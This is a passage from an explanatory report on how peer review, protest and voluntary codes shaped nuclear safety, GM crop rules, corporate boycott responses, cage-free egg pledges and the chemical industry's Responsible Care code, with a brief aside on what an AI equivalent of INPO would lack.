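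Every company that runs an American commercial reactor belongs to INPO. Traditionally, a team of about 20 people has visited each plant roughly every two years and stayed about two weeks. Some work at other companies' plants, so they know the job and take ideas home. They watch the control room, follow maintenance crews and interview staff. The team discusses its findings with the plant's managers and the company's chief executive, and the company must reply with a plan to fix each problem.

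INPO also monitors plants between visits. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO collects data on everything from single components to a plant's power output, and managers can compare their reactors with the rest of the industry. If a review or the data reveal a serious enough gap, INPO writes up an "area for improvement".

After each evaluation, INPO grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but shows them to all the chief executives at a closed annual meeting. Executives whose plants do well are praised, and those whose plants do badly have to face the others. Rees regards this embarrassment as one of INPO's strongest tools because it brings control-room problems to the attention of the one person who can order the money to fix them.

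The grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. The utilities own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to INPO and charges less for plants with better grades. A company that lost its INPO membership could therefore lose its insurance.

Plants improved a great deal over the following decades. In 1980 the average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the early 1990s it had fewer than two. Workers' collective radiation dose per reactor has fallen by more than four-fifths since 1980. Plants produced 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s, largely because they break down less. No American commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island.

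INPO was only one reason plants became safer. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, some of the worst plants closed, and operators gained experience. Profit helped too, because after states opened their electricity markets in the late 1990s, many plants earned money only when they were running. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not get worse at plants sold to companies in those markets, and may have improved slightly.

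### Would it work without a regulator?

The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* attributes the industry's support for INPO to the recognition that a serious accident anywhere would threaten every reactor owner. Federal law also requires the owners of all the other reactors to contribute, currently more than $150 million per reactor, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers.

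A made-up example shows why this changes behaviour. Suppose a $30 million improvement at one badly run plant would cut the chance of a disaster by half a percentage point. A disaster would cost the owner $4 billion, so the improvement would save it $20 million on average, less than the improvement costs. But if shutdowns and new rules after a disaster would also cost 30 other companies $1 billion each, the improvement is worth $150 million to them together. They gain by forcing the owner to make it, and INPO lets them do that.

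Shared fear was still not enough at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant. INPO had criticised it for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then bluntly blamed the company's top management, and the chief executive and president left the following year. Rees concludes that INPO depends on the NRC, which he calls a "gorilla in the closet". Executives listen to their peers partly because they know the NRC will step in if they don't.

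Japan had peer review but a weaker regulator. Its industry set up a review body in 2005, and the Tokyo Electric Power Company, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the global industry had created after Chernobyl. Neither body got the company to prepare for a large tsunami. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament later found that the regulators had colluded with the company. This is only one case, and preparing for a tsunami is harder than keeping operators awake, but it fits Rees's view.

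The American system also has weaknesses. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving a thin metal lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the problem in time. Outsiders also can't easily check INPO's judgement. The campaign group Public Citizen sued to obtain INPO reports from the NRC, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could keep them confidential. Defenders of confidentiality say managers would hide problems if their admissions became public.

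It also helped that the utilities were mostly local monopolies in the 1980s. They lost no customers by teaching each other, and state regulators often let them pass on the cost of improvements. An INPO for AI would not have this advantage.

The NRC and INPO still work closely, and they jointly prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the country's official account of its nuclear safety. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and decide on new reactors within 18 months. If that makes the regulator weaker, INPO may lose some influence too.

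### Germany's exit

Germany took the opposite course and closed all its reactors, though its policy changed along the way. The Greens first joined a national government in 1998. In 2000 they and the Social Democrats negotiated a phase-out with the utilities, which became law in 2002. The law banned new plants and limited how much more electricity each existing plant could generate, based on a working life of about 32 years. The companies accepted the deal because they could run their plants for years without further political interference, and perhaps because they hoped a friendlier government would change the law.

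In 2010 Angela Merkel's coalition extended the lives of Germany's nuclear plants by an average of 12 years. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at Fukushima Daiichi. Three days later Merkel suspended the extension. The government took the oldest reactors offline, and in June parliament voted by a large majority to close eight plants permanently and the other nine by the end of 2022.

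German reactors had not become more dangerous in those three days. Germany does not face tsunamis like Japan's, and the government's expert commission found that German plants were better protected against floods and power cuts than Fukushima had been. According to *Atomkraft Nein Danke*, a student thesis on the reversal, Britain, France and the United States did little beyond reviewing their plants' safety.

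The difference probably comes from what the movement had already built. Germany had a large anti-nuclear public, a Green party in parliament and a recent exit law to go back to. An important state election two weeks after the accident also gave the Greens their first state premier. Harrison's estimate that protest raised the chance of the exit by 10 to 30 percentage points seems reasonable, though it may be low if it leaves out the party the protesters founded.

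The second exit law held even after Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut Germany's gas supply in 2022. The government delayed closing the last three reactors by only three and a half months, until 15 April 2023. It had agreed to pay the utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation.

### Deaths from replacement coal

The exit removed any risk of a meltdown at those plants, but other sources had to replace their electricity. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what those sources were and whom they harmed. They trained a statistical model on hourly data from German power plants to predict how much each plant would produce under given conditions. They then ran the model as if the closed reactors had stayed open, compared the result with what had happened, and estimated the extra air pollution and the deaths it was likely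 to cause.

Coal plants and imports filled most of the gap. The economists put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from air pollution deaths. The figure that drew the most attention, for example in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), was 1,100 extra deaths a year. Jarvis and colleagues (2022) lowered the total cost in the published version of the study to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

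The lower accident risk was probably not worth that much. If a Fukushima-scale accident in Germany would cost €200 billion, the closures would have had to prevent an accident with a yearly chance of 1.5% to 4% to justify €3 billion to €8 billion a year. The world has had two accidents on that scale in roughly 20,000 years of reactor operation, counting each reactor separately. At that rate, all 17 German reactors together would have had a yearly chance of about 0.17%, roughly a ninth of the lower figure. A German accident could cost more than €200 billion, but German plants were probably also safer than the world average.

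The study's main weakness is that it assumes wind and solar power would have grown just as much without the nuclear exit. Supporters of the exit argue that the decision to close reactors sped up that growth. If it did, the closures deserve some credit for the coal that wind and solar later displaced. But Germany could also have built the same wind and solar farms and closed coal plants first, which would have saved more lives.

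### Countries that changed their minds

Several governments have loosened their restrictions on nuclear power since 2025, mostly because they worry about energy security, emissions and rising demand for electricity. Belgium was the first. In May 2025 its parliament voted 102 to 8, with 31 abstentions, to repeal a 2003 law that banned new plants and required existing ones to close after 40 years. Two more reactors closed that year anyway, leaving two of the original seven in operation. The government now wants to buy the whole fleet from the French company Engie. The two sides still disagreed about the price in November and gave themselves until 12 December 2026, according to *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026) from World Nuclear News, the industry's own news service.

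Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and again in 2011, after Fukushima. In September 2026 their Senate voted 81 to 51 to give final approval to a law that prepares for the return of nuclear power. The Associated Press' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026) reports that the law does not authorise any reactors, and that Italy still has no permanent storage site for the waste from its old reactors.

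Switzerland's ban on new nuclear plants, which voters approved in 2017, is still in force. Parliament agreed in June 2026 to lift it, but opponents collected more than 131,800 signatures, well over the 50,000 needed to force a popular vote (World Nuclear News, *Swiss citizens may get to vote on construction of new reactors*, 2026). Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power, foie gras and naturalisation* gives the date as 28 February 2027.

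Taiwan shut its last reactor in 2025 under its "nuclear-free homeland" policy. On 28 November 2026, about 62% of voters backed a referendum to abolish the policy, according to preliminary results in World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). The vote does not restart any plant, as Wu (2026) explains in *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy*. The cabinet says it will first need assurance of safety, a solution for nuclear waste and social consensus.

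## Why did Europe restrict GM crops, and have the restrictions lasted?

Between 1996 and 1999, nearly every large European supermarket chain dropped GM ingredients and the European Union (EU) stopped approving new GM crops, even though opponents could point to no accident comparable to a nuclear meltdown. Some of the restrictions that followed are still in force, and others will loosen under a law the EU adopted in June 2026.

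Scientists usually make a GM crop by inserting a gene from another species. Two kinds dominated the early market. Monsanto's Roundup Ready soya survives glyphosate, the weedkiller that the American company sold as Roundup, so farmers can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Bt maize carries a gene from a soil bacterium and makes a protein that poisons certain caterpillars. Both could save farmers money or work, but shoppers saw no benefit.

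### Soya, mad cows and supermarkets

European shoppers did not reject GM food at first. In 1996 the British chain Sainsbury's sold paste made from GM tomatoes for less than ordinary tomato paste. The cans were labelled "genetically altered" and outsold all their competitors that summer, according to Mohorčich (2018) in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us*, a study meant to help advocates of lab-grown meat.

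American soya reached Europe the same year, with GM and ordinary beans mixed together. Monsanto and the American soya growers told British retailers they would not separate the two, according to The Nation's *The Politics of Food*, a 1999 article sympathetic to the campaigners. Manufacturers put soya into many processed foods, so shoppers could not avoid it the way they could avoid the tomato paste.

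Monsanto introduced GM crops to Europe at a bad time. In March 1996 the British government, which had long insisted that beef was safe, announced that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. The news led people to distrust official assurances about food. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth urged shoppers and supermarkets to refuse GM ingredients, which campaigners called "Frankenfoods". Protesters in decontamination suits pulled up trial crops in front of the cameras.

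The frozen-food chain Iceland was the first to drop GM ingredients. Its technical manager, Bill Wadsworth, recalled a meeting in September 1997 at which a biotech executive called him "a backward European who doesn't like change". Within weeks he was in Brazil arranging a supply of non-GM soya. In 1998 Iceland announced that its own-brand food would contain no GM ingredients and pointed out to customers that its rivals' food did. The other chains received many letters and calls about GM food, and by the spring of 1999 all the big ones had followed Iceland.

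Public opinion was shifting at the same time. In surveys across Europe between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece. In the Netherlands it barely changed, from 22% to 25%.

### The weak point in the food chain

The sociologist Rachel Schurman argues in *Fighting "Frankenfoods"* (2004) that the structure of the food industry was a primary reason the movement against GM crops succeeded in Western Europe. Farmers sell to grain traders, who sell to processors, who sell to retailers. Each depends on the next to buy its goods, so a supermarket's refusal to stock a product affects every supplier back to the farm.

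*Targeting capital* (Schurman and Munro, 2009) compared the British campaign with a similar one in the United States that had a negligible effect. Four chains made more than 70% of grocery sales in Britain, while the top four in the United States made only 27%, according to a blog's summary of the article (*Reading Summaries (9)*, 2017). British chains could therefore dictate terms to suppliers. They were also vulnerable, because they competed fiercely for the same customers, often on quality, and sold many products under their own names.

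Supermarkets needed little pressure to give up GM soya, as the inequality for corporate concessions shows. Suppose a chain sells £2 billion of own-brand food a year and would pay an extra £1 million for non-GM soya. If a campaign drove away 1% of those sales, the chain would lose £20 million in revenue and, at a 25% margin, £5 million in profit. Switching is cheaper if the chain sees more than a 20% chance of that loss. Each rival that switches makes the loss more likely, because worried customers then have an alternative, as they did once SC Johnson sold sprays without CFCs. Supermarkets had almost nothing to gain by holding out, since most of the savings from GM soya went to farmers and seed companies.

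Monsanto would never have agreed to give up GM seeds, but the campaign could hurt it anyway. Grain traders such as Cargill began to store GM and ordinary crops separately. Some farmers outside the EU avoided GM seeds because they feared they could not sell the harvest in Europe. American soya exports to Europe fell from $2.1 billion in 1996 to $1.1 billion in 1999, partly because soya prices fell sharply. Several of the world's largest companies cut their investment in agriculture or sold their agricultural divisions, according to the publisher's description of Schurman and Munro's *Fighting for the Future of Food*.

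### Why blaming Monsanto worked

Campaigners needed someone to blame for an ingredient that nobody could see, and they chose Monsanto, casting it as "the ugly American". Monsanto made this easy. Its British spokeswoman told campaigners that people would have Roundup Ready soya "whether they like it or not". In the summer of 1998 the company launched an advertising campaign to win over the British public, just before a television programme reported that GM potatoes had harmed laboratory rats.

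Schurman and Munro (2010), in *Activism and the new agricultural biotechnologies*, trace this behaviour to the industry's culture. Its scientists were excited about the technology, and managers marketed it as aggressively as any other expensive new product. The hype and hubris outraged activists and "played into their hands". Supermarkets came to see the American companies as a liability. In October 1999 Monsanto's chairman, Robert Shapiro, apologised to Greenpeace for enthusiasm that could look like "condescension or indeed arrogance".

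Singling out Monsanto worked partly because its conduct made the accusations believable, and a more tactful company might have been harder to target. Supermarkets could easily drop GM ingredients and take the popular side, which also helped the campaign.

Outside pressure can also change arguments inside a company. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German drug companies, found that protest weakened the position of executives who championed biotechnology and divided the leadership. Some companies moved investment away from biotechnology projects in Germany. But medicines made with the same gene-splicing techniques won acceptance worldwide, and *Opposition to transgenic technologies* notes that there are no "Frankenpills" on protest posters. Patients have a reason to accept gene splicing that food shoppers lack, because they need the medicines it produces, such as insulin.

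### How five governments stopped approvals

Since 1990 EU law had required special approval for every GM crop because of how it was made, whatever its properties. Member countries could object to an application. Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg often objected or asked for more data, and Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth helped their officials find critical papers and experts. One activist told Schurman and Munro that the companies' applications were so sketchy that they were easy to criticise. By 1998 the approval system had stalled.

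In June 1999 France, Italy, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules. Together they held 30 of the EU's 87 weighted votes, and 26 were enough to deny a crop the majority it needed. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could have approved crops itself after a deadlock, but it did not.

The moratorium was therefore never binding, but in 2003 the EU replaced it with rules that were. Companies must submit each GM food or crop for a safety assessment, and food with more than 0.9% of an approved GM ingredient must carry a label. Businesses must also keep records that trace GM products through the supply chain. The Nation's *A High-Level Food Fight* called labelling a "fiendishly clever" way to keep GM food out without breaking trade rules, because shoppers would not buy food with such a label. Townsend (2003) reported in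 *The Observer* that a trade body representing 90% of Britain's high-street shops had already told Tony Blair's government that the shops would not stock GM food even if he won the public over.

Approvals resumed in May 2004 with a GM sweetcorn. The labelling law has a large gap, because it doesn't cover meat, milk and eggs from animals fed on GM crops. Europe still imports a great deal of GM soya for animal feed, which shoppers don't see.

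Campaigners had unusual advantages. Before the campaign took off, 69% of Austrians already opposed GM food, and a few governments could halt the whole system. *Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets* attributes the victory to "peculiar circumstances" and calls it rare in EU policymaking. Harrison estimates that protest made the moratorium 30 to 50 percentage points more likely, which leaves room for these other causes. An earlier victory came in 1995, when the European Parliament rejected a law on biotechnology patents by 240 votes to 188, but it passed a modified version two years later.

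### The United States, New Zealand and Britain

American companies and agencies had settled the main question of how to regulate gene technology a decade before the European campaign. In 1986 the White House issued the Coordinated Framework, which relied on existing laws for food, pesticides and plant pests instead of a new law for gene technology. Monsanto had asked the Reagan administration for some regulation to reassure the public. Wolt and Wolf (2018), in *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*, explain that agencies would look at the product rather than the process used to make it, and that anyone who wanted a rule had to show the need for it. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration decided that most GM foods needed no special approval, and consulting it is still voluntary.

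American opponents had no approval vote to block, so some sued. One case, over GM alfalfa, reached the Supreme Court. The Department of Agriculture had to carry out a full environmental review, which drew 135,000 public comments, and then approved the crop without restrictions in 2011. Nearly 90% of American soya was GM by 2006.

The exceptions fit Schurman's explanation, because in each case the pressure fell on companies that sold familiar food under well-known brands. Fast-food chains and other large buyers worried about campaigns against their French fries, and the GM potato disappeared from the market. In 1999 Gerber, Heinz and Frito-Lay dropped GM ingredients. Protest also helped keep GM wheat off the market.

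Protest against GM crops can fade after defeat, as in New Zealand, or after victory, as in Britain. O'Brien's *If You Plant It, They Will Come* counts protests in both countries from 1996 to 2016. New Zealand paused the release of GM organisms while a royal commission studied them, and the commission recommended careful use. Protesters demanded a permanent ban, but the pause ended in October 2003 and active protest collapsed. In Britain, protest peaked in 1999 and fell as the government stepped back from commercial planting. The government instead ran 258 large field trials, and activists destroyed trial crops on about 50 occasions, a third of them openly. O'Brien counts both campaigns as successes, even though New Zealand's protesters lost on their main demand, because neither country went on to large-scale commercial growing.

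### Did the restrictions address a real hazard?

Scientists broadly agree that approved GM foods are as safe to eat as ordinary ones. Wolt and Wolf cite a 2015 finding that 88% of American scientists considered GM food safe, compared with 37% of the public. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed the evidence and found no sign that eating GM food had harmed people's health. Arpad Pusztai, the researcher behind the rat study, lost his job, and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, judged his work flawed. This evidence doesn't prove that every future GM crop will be safe, which is a reason to check each one.

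The environmental concerns were better supported. The British field trials found fewer weeds and seeds, and fewer of some insects, in GM beet and oilseed rape than in ordinary fields of those crops, which could leave less food for birds. GM maize was better for wildlife than ordinary maize. The differences came from the weedkillers that farmers used. In the Americas, heavy reliance on glyphosate has also produced weeds that survive it. A rule about weedkillers would have dealt with this hazard more directly, and would also have covered herbicide-tolerant crops bred without inserting genes. Activists destroyed some of the plots in the British trials that found this harm.

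Getting a GM crop approved in Europe costs up to €10 million and takes more than ten years, according to Food Online's *The European Parliament Approves The New Legislation On New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* (2026). No company will pay €10 million for approval of a crop that would earn it €5 million, however safe the crop is. The expense favours large companies like Monsanto over small breeders and public laboratories.

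Critics of the campaign say the delay did far more harm in poor countries, usually citing golden rice. In 2000 Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced this rice, which has added genes for making beta-carotene, a substance the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year of going blind. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated that delay had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India alone over the previous decade. In 2016 more than 100 Nobel laureates called on Greenpeace to end its opposition.

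Greenpeace replied that nobody was blocking golden rice, that the crop was still not ready after more than 20 years of research, and that vitamin supplements, fortified food and varied diets already worked. The record partly supports this. The first version contained little beta-carotene, a much better one followed in 2005, and in 2014 the institute developing the crop reported disappointing yields. Wesseler and Zilberman assumed that the rice had been available since the early 2000s, so their figure is probably too high. But opponents did obstruct the rice later. Protesters tore up a trial in the Philippines in 2013, and after the government approved the rice in 2021, Greenpeace and a farmers' group went to court and had the permit revoked in 2024.

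Europe's restrictions had at most an indirect effect on golden rice. Mohorčich describes European fears spreading abroad and poor exporters worrying about losing European customers. But families in Asia would have eaten the rice themselves, and EU law did not stop their governments from approving it.

### A trade ruling and a right to refuse

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the moratorium at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had caused "undue delay" in approving GM products, and that bans in six member countries lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe or whether the EU could require approval for them. The moratorium had ended by then, and the stricter law remained in force.

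Approval for growing a GM crop remained almost impossible to get. In 2010 the EU allowed farmers to plant a potato called Amflora, but its maker soon withdrew it and a court annulled the approval in 2013. That left one crop, a Bt maize approved in 1998, which farmers grow mainly in Spain.

In 2015 the EU gave member countries the right to ban the growing of a GM crop even after the EU had approved it. A government no longer had to claim that a crop was dangerous and could instead give reasons such as farm policy, land use or economic effects. Within months, 19 of the 28 countries had used this power for all or part of their territory. The bans now had a firmer legal basis, although they had less to do with safety.

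### What the EU changed in 2026

Newer gene-editing techniques, such as CRISPR, can change a plant's DNA at a chosen place without leaving any foreign gene behind. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made this way still counted as GM under the existing rules. But laboratories often cannot tell an edited plant from one with the same natural mutation, so inspectors could not reliably enforce the ruling.

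On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted a law on "new genomic techniques", which covers gene editing and the insertion of genes from plants that could crossbreed with the crop. According to the European Commission, the law entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, all plants made with these techniques remain under the old GM rules. The new law divides these plants into two categories, while older GM crops with genes from unrelated species stay under the old rules.

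| Rules from July 2028 | Approval before sale | Label on food | Can a country ban growing it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1: changes that could occur naturally or through ordinary breeding | No, only a check that the plant qualifies | No, only on seed | No |
| Category 2: more complex changes | Yes, with some simpler steps | Yes | Yes |
| Crops with genes from unrelated species | Yes | Yes | Yes |

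A potato that resists disease because of a gene from a wild potato could qualify for category 1. The law excludes any plant edited to survive weedkiller or kill insects from that category, however small the change. *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), the text of the law, cites the risk of resistant weeds and heavier spraying for weedkiller-tolerant plants, and possible harm to pollinators for insect-killing ones. These exclusions address the environmental hazard better than the old rules did. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

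The campaigners of the 1990s have therefore kept most of the restrictions they won on the crops they were fighting. Roundup Ready soya would fail the new test both because it contains a bacterial gene and because it tolerates a weedkiller. GMWatch, which opposes GM crops, accepts in *Review 606* that the industry has failed to roll back the restrictions on older crops, but sees the 2026 law as a victory for the industry. *Szakmai szervezetek jogi fellépést sürgetnek az új uniós génkezelési technikákkal szemben* (Ancsy, 2026) reports that campaign groups in Hungary warned that 94% of the plants covered by the law could fall into category 1.

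The law may still change before it applies. In September 2026 the EU's courts published challenges from Slovakia and a group of German organic plant breeders (GMWatch, *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*). England loosened its own rules on gene editing after Britain left the EU, and those rules have also been challenged in court. A judge ruled against ministers in 2026, and *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing* (Case, 2026) reported that the court would consider in November what ministers must do in response.

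## How often do companies give way, and how often do voluntary schemes work?

Histories of CFCs, tobacco or GM crops are a poor guide to how often pressure or cooperation works, because people tend to write about unusual campaigns. Researchers have compared hundreds of protests, boycotts and chemical plants. They found less dramatic results than in the famous cases, and they measured success in different ways.

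### What protests do to share prices

In 2007 the sociologists Brayden King and Sarah Soule published a study of protests against publicly traded American companies. It covered all 342 protests that the New York Times reported between 1962 and 1990 and for which they had share prices. The issues ranged from wages to racial discrimination, and 38 protests concerned nuclear dangers.

King and Soule measured how far each share price departed from what the rest of the market would have predicted. For each day,

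abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return),

where a and b describe how the share had moved with the market over an earlier period of 239 days. Suppose a is zero and a share usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market. If it rises 0.7% on a day when the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5%. They added up these figures from 20 trading days before each protest, because news of a protest often gets out early, to five days after it.

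On average the shares ended up about 1% lower than expected, a loss of $100 million for a company worth $10 billion. But some of the companies had other important news in the same weeks, such as a lawsuit or layoffs. Among the 274 protests without such news, the average fall was only 0.4%, or $40 million for the same company, although it was almost 1% when averaged a different way.

The subject of the protest mattered most. Share prices did about 4 percentage points worse when protesters complained about the treatment of workers, and about 5.5 points worse when they complained on behalf of consumers. Environmental protests had no clear effect. The number of protesters and calls for a boycott also had no clear effect, though only 7% of the protests included such a call. Each extra paragraph in the newspaper's report was associated with a further fall of about 0.1 points.

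These results are discouraging for people who protest about a danger to the general public, because investors reacted to signs of trouble with workers and customers, whom a company needs every day. The study also covers only investors' first reaction, and a company can get through a bad month without changing anything.

### Which boycotts won

King's *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) examined whether companies gave in to boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of the 144 companies, 53 (37%) conceded, according to NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*.

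Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation had recently declined. A recent fall in sales made no significant difference. In the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work*, King says the typical boycott "doesn't have much impact on sales revenue". Companies seem to give in mainly to protect their image. But some campaigns do hurt sales. Soule (2021), in *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors*, cites a 4.7% drop after the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s.

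The 37% figure probably overstates how often boycotts work, because it leaves out boycotts that no major newspaper covered. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) also relied on boycotts covered by national papers, in a sample of 133, and cites past studies that put the success rate of prominent boycotts at a quarter or more. In that sample, the target's share price fell by an average of half a percent after a boycott was announced, and by 0.7% for each later day of national coverage, according to the Kellogg School of Management.

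Many of the demands were cheap to meet. In 2001 the civil rights campaigner Jesse Jackson threatened Toyota with a boycott over an advertisement that showed a black man with a gold Toyota logo on his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and promised to spend 35% more with minority-owned businesses. The most common complaints in King's later sample were religious (23%), often from conservative Christian groups, and only 11% were environmental. Dropping an advertisement costs a car maker almost nothing, so we can't use the success rate of demands like that to predict how companies would respond to a demand to stop selling cars.

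Companies can also answer a boycott without conceding. In 1990 a Christian group boycotted Burger King for sponsoring television programmes the group considered immoral. Two months later the company bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for "traditional American values on television". McDonnell and King describe such messages as a way to dilute criticism without accepting that the critics have a point.

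Some companies become harder to monitor after a boycott. Researchers writing in Fortune (2017) say that boycotted companies cut their donations to politicians but then lobby in ways they do not have to disclose as fully. The researchers warn that a successful boycott may be a "hollow or temporary victory".

There is also evidence that pressure makes companies easier to deal with later. *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* follows 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009. It argues that companies under repeated attack defend themselves by publishing social responsibility reports or setting up a board committee on the subject, and that these steps make them more receptive to later demands from activist shareholders. If so, confrontation can make it easier for other people to engage with a company. But a company that has a committee and listens to its shareholders may still have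 no rule that limits what it does.

### The campaign for cage-free eggs

Campaigns for cage-free eggs offer the best recent record of pressure on one company after another. A decade ago most American laying hens lived in wire cages, each with less floor space than a sheet of letter paper. Animal protection groups such as The Humane League asked restaurants, hotels, caterers, supermarkets and food manufacturers to stop buying eggs from caged hens.

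Campaigners usually choose companies with well-known brands and press a few at a time. They tend to start with a private request and can offer public praise in return for a promise. If the company refuses, they turn to petitions, social media and calls to executives, then to protests at its shops and offices. The campaign ends when the company publishes a pledge with a deadline. Campaigners can then press its competitors, who find it harder to claim that the change is impossible. McDonald's made its American pledge in September 2015, and many other chains soon made their own.

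By May 2024 campaigners had won nearly 2,600 cage-free egg pledges worldwide, and 1,199 companies had finished switching, according to The Baja Post's *New Data Shows 89% of Cage-Free Egg Commitments Are Fulfilled* (2024). These figures come from the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal protection groups that runs many of the campaigns. In the alliance's 2025 count, companies had kept 92% of the pledges due by the end of 2024, according to Sarfas's *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*. The count covered 1,147 companies, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*. It does not include the many American pledges due in 2025.

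That is a high rate for promises that no court can enforce. As the earlier inequality shows, a company that has conceded under pressure has less reason to keep its word once the pressure fades, so campaigners keep it up. The Open Wing Alliance ranks companies in five sectors every year, according to The Humane League. The alliance (Open Wing Alliance, 2025) calls companies that keep their promises "Early Birds" and those that stall "Bad Eggs", and warns the "Bad Eggs" about their reputations.

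The 92% figure may still exaggerate the benefit to hens because it counts companies rather than eggs, as a commenter pointed out in the forum discussion *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments*. For example, suppose nine hotel groups each buy a million eggs a year and one supermarket buys 91 million. If only the supermarket breaks its promise, companies have kept 90% of the pledges, but only 9% of the eggs have become cage-free.

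A company can also meet its pledge without changing all the eggs it buys. The Open Wing Alliance (2026) celebrated Lagardère Travel Retail, which runs more than 4,900 shops at airports and stations, for reaching 100% cage-free eggs after working with campaigners. In Asia, only 62% of that was physical cage-free eggs, and the company also used credits, which pay for cage-free production elsewhere.

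Figures for the whole American flock avoid both problems. About 5% of hens lived outside cages in 2015, according to *Cage-free in the US*, another forum discussion. The share had reached 45.7% by August 2025 and 48% by May 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026).

It's less clear how much of this the campaigns caused. Eleven American states have banned the production or sale of eggs from caged hens, and a supermarket that keeps its pledge in one of those states may only be obeying the law. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* warns that such laws could explain some of the pledges. It adds that the EU banned the barest cages in 2012 but still allows larger ones with some furnishings. In *Cage-free in the US* a participant guessed that donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, were more than 85% responsible for the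 progress worldwide. The participant spent five minutes on the guess and admitted that such questions are hard.

The campaigns probably helped bring about the laws too, since a company that has already paid to switch has little reason to fight a rule that makes its competitors do the same. DuPont made a similar calculation about CFCs. But the change was affordable, because although cage-free eggs cost more, eggs are a small part of what most restaurants and hotels spend. The campaigners also asked companies to buy different eggs, not to stop selling them.

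### The chemical industry's code

The best-studied voluntary scheme is Responsible Care, a chemical industry code that began after a disaster in India. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so no company could restore its reputation alone. In 1989 the industry's main trade association adopted the code and required all its members to follow it.

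Jennifer Nash compared such codes across American industries and found them only where the public saw the industry as unsafe or untrustworthy. Public anger was therefore behind this scheme too, though no campaign group negotiated it.

Responsible Care contained more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. These covered what companies had to organise, but set no limit on what they could release. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but could meet that requirement with a plan to use less office paper. Companies graded their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the code, but never did so in the first decade.

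The business scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the code worked. They used the reports of toxic releases that American law had recently begun to require, covering 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the releases by toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic kind of chemical counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, a common disinfectant. They then compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry.

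Companies that joined Responsible Care polluted more than similar companies that did not, and they improved no faster afterwards. In some statistical models they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer significant after allowing for permanent differences between companies. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the code did harm.

The industry as a whole still cut its toxic emissions, weighted in this way, by nearly half. Non-members made cuts faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. Possible reasons are that campaigners and regulators paid more attention to companies outside the scheme, and that all companies now had to publish their emissions, whether or not they had joined. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the industry was cleaning up mainly because of public pressure and more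 efficient production.

Responsible Care covered more than emissions, and later research on its first years is mixed. By one estimate, members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution from 1988 to 2001 than comparable plants outside the scheme. But research on 2,963 plants over the same years found that the scheme made accidents less likely at members' plants. Preventing accidents may have appealed to members more than cutting routine pollution, because an explosion can also destroy a company's own equipment and kill its workers.

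### Why the worst polluters joined

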